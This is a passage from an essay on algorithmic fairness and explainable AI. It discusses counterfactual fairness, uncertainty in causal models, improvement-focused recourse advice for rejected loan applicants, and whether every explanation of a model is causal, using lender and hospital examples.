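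Their example is Nora, a Latina woman whose mortgage application an algorithm rejected. To decide whether she would have got the mortgage if she had not been Latina, we have to imagine a similar world in which she isn't, and people can reasonably disagree about which world is most similar. If Nora had applied to our lender from a flagged postcode, it would still refuse a non-Latina Nora who lived at the same address, but it would probably approve one whose family had been free to live elsewhere.

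Kasirzadeh and Smart would allow such reasoning, but they ask developers to state what they take race to be, why, whom they consulted and what they are holding fixed. An auditor can also avoid part of the problem by asking about events instead of identities. For example, an auditor could ask where these applicants would live if the city had never segregated its housing. That question is hard, but historians and economists can look for evidence, and nobody has to imagine a person with a different race.

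### When the graph is uncertain

Even people who accept race as a cause may not know the right equations. Kusner and colleagues concede that data generally can't prove these equations wrong, even data from experiments on every variable. In our lender example, we assumed that everyone in group A with a flagged postcode would also have had one in group B, which gave the refused applicant an 83% chance of approval in group A. If a person's address in one group reveals nothing about their address in the other, the chance is 90%. If nobody would have a flagged postcode in both groups, it is 100%. All three assumptions fit the records perfectly, and no experiment could show which is right, because we never see the same person grow up in both groups.

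The lender fails under all three, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict here. In closer cases it could, and Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring a model to be approximately fair under each of several competing causal models. Auditors may also lack more basic information, such as complete records of people's race or sex. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that they can't directly apply variants of counterfactual fairness when those records are incomplete.

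### Advice that improves nothing

Causal knowledge also matters for recourse, the advice that lenders give to rejected applicants. A change that reverses the model's decision may not make the applicant more likely to repay, as when US borrowers ask for higher credit limits to improve their credit scores.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, which means reversing the model's prediction, from improvement, which means changing the real outcome. In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, but they would be just as likely to be infected. Getting vaccinated would lower their risk of infection.

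Their method therefore looks for the action a that costs the person least while keeping

γ(a) = P(Y_after = 1 | do(a), x_before)

above a chosen target. Y_after = 1 means a good outcome after the action, and x_before is the person's record before it. Suppose a lender wants at least an 80% chance of repayment from a rejected applicant, who could do any of the following:

| Action | Time it takes | Model's decision afterwards | Chance of repaying |
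|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Refuse | 60% |
| Ask for a higher credit limit | An hour | Approve | 60% |
| Move to a permanent contract | Two months | Refuse | 82% |
| Pay off a credit card | Six months | Approve | 85% |

A counterfactual explanation based on the easiest change would recommend the higher credit limit. König and colleagues would instead recommend the permanent contract. They think it would be wrong to hide an easier way to improve just because the current model doesn't take it into account. They would have the lender use the same causal knowledge to build a model that does.

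Improvement is also safer for the applicant. If many people raise their credit limits to get loans, the lender will find that high limits no longer predict repayment and will retrain its model. Someone who followed the old advice may then be refused, but any accurate model should give a better score to someone who has become more likely to repay. König and colleagues tested their method on wholly or partly simulated data and found that it led to both improvement and acceptance when the causal knowledge was correct. If the lender's causal graph is wrong, its advice could still be useless.

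None of this helps a flagged applicant in the segregation case, whose prospects are already as good as anyone's. Moving house would win them the loan without improving their prospects. They need grounds to contest the decision, and König and colleagues treat providing those as a separate purpose of explanations. An explanation used to contest a decision has to describe the model accurately, while advice has to reflect how the world works. König and colleagues add that gaming a model may be justified if its task is morally questionable. In the job-loss case, someone who worked for the closing employer could improve their prospects by finding a secure job, but our lender would still refuse them because of their postcode.

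### Whether every explanation is causal

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise" and sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two are about the data (what explains their distribution and what generated them), two about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs and how its internal parts work), and two about single decisions (why the model made this one and what would have changed it). Karimi then offers two theorems, that anyone who had the true causal model could answer all six questions completely and that anyone with a wrong causal model will get at least one wrong.

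The theorems prove less than the slogan suggests. Karimi defines a complete answer as the one the true causal model gives, so having that model is unsurprisingly enough. Karimi defends this definition as an ideal, like the best possible predictor in statistics. The other theorem assumes that any two causal models differ in their answers to the six questions taken together. A wrong model must therefore get some question wrong, but it may still correctly answer the one someone is asking.

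Our lender is a counterexample to the stronger claim that every explanation requires knowledge of causes in the world. An auditor can check whether the lender uses group membership directly by reading the formula, or by changing the group entry and running the model again. The lender doesn't use it directly in either the segregation case or the job-loss case, so an auditor who believed the wrong history would still reach the right answer. The auditor doesn't need the history to find that postcodes are a proxy for group membership either, only figures on who lives where.

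Changing an input is a causal experiment, as Karimi could reply, but it is an experiment on the model. Karimi also separates the causal model of the world from that of the AI system, and an auditor with access to the system can study its causal model without knowing the world's. Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, similarly separates explanations of a model from explanations of the phenomenon it describes. Karimi concedes that explanations based on correlations may be enough for detecting biases, and that how much causal knowledge people need depends on their purpose, so little disagreement remains.

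If a law bans any direct use of a trait, checking for direct use is enough to tell whether a model breaks the law, but not whether the model is fair. An auditor who checked the car insurer's models for direct use of race would pass the model that overcharges one group and fail the model that treats both groups alike.
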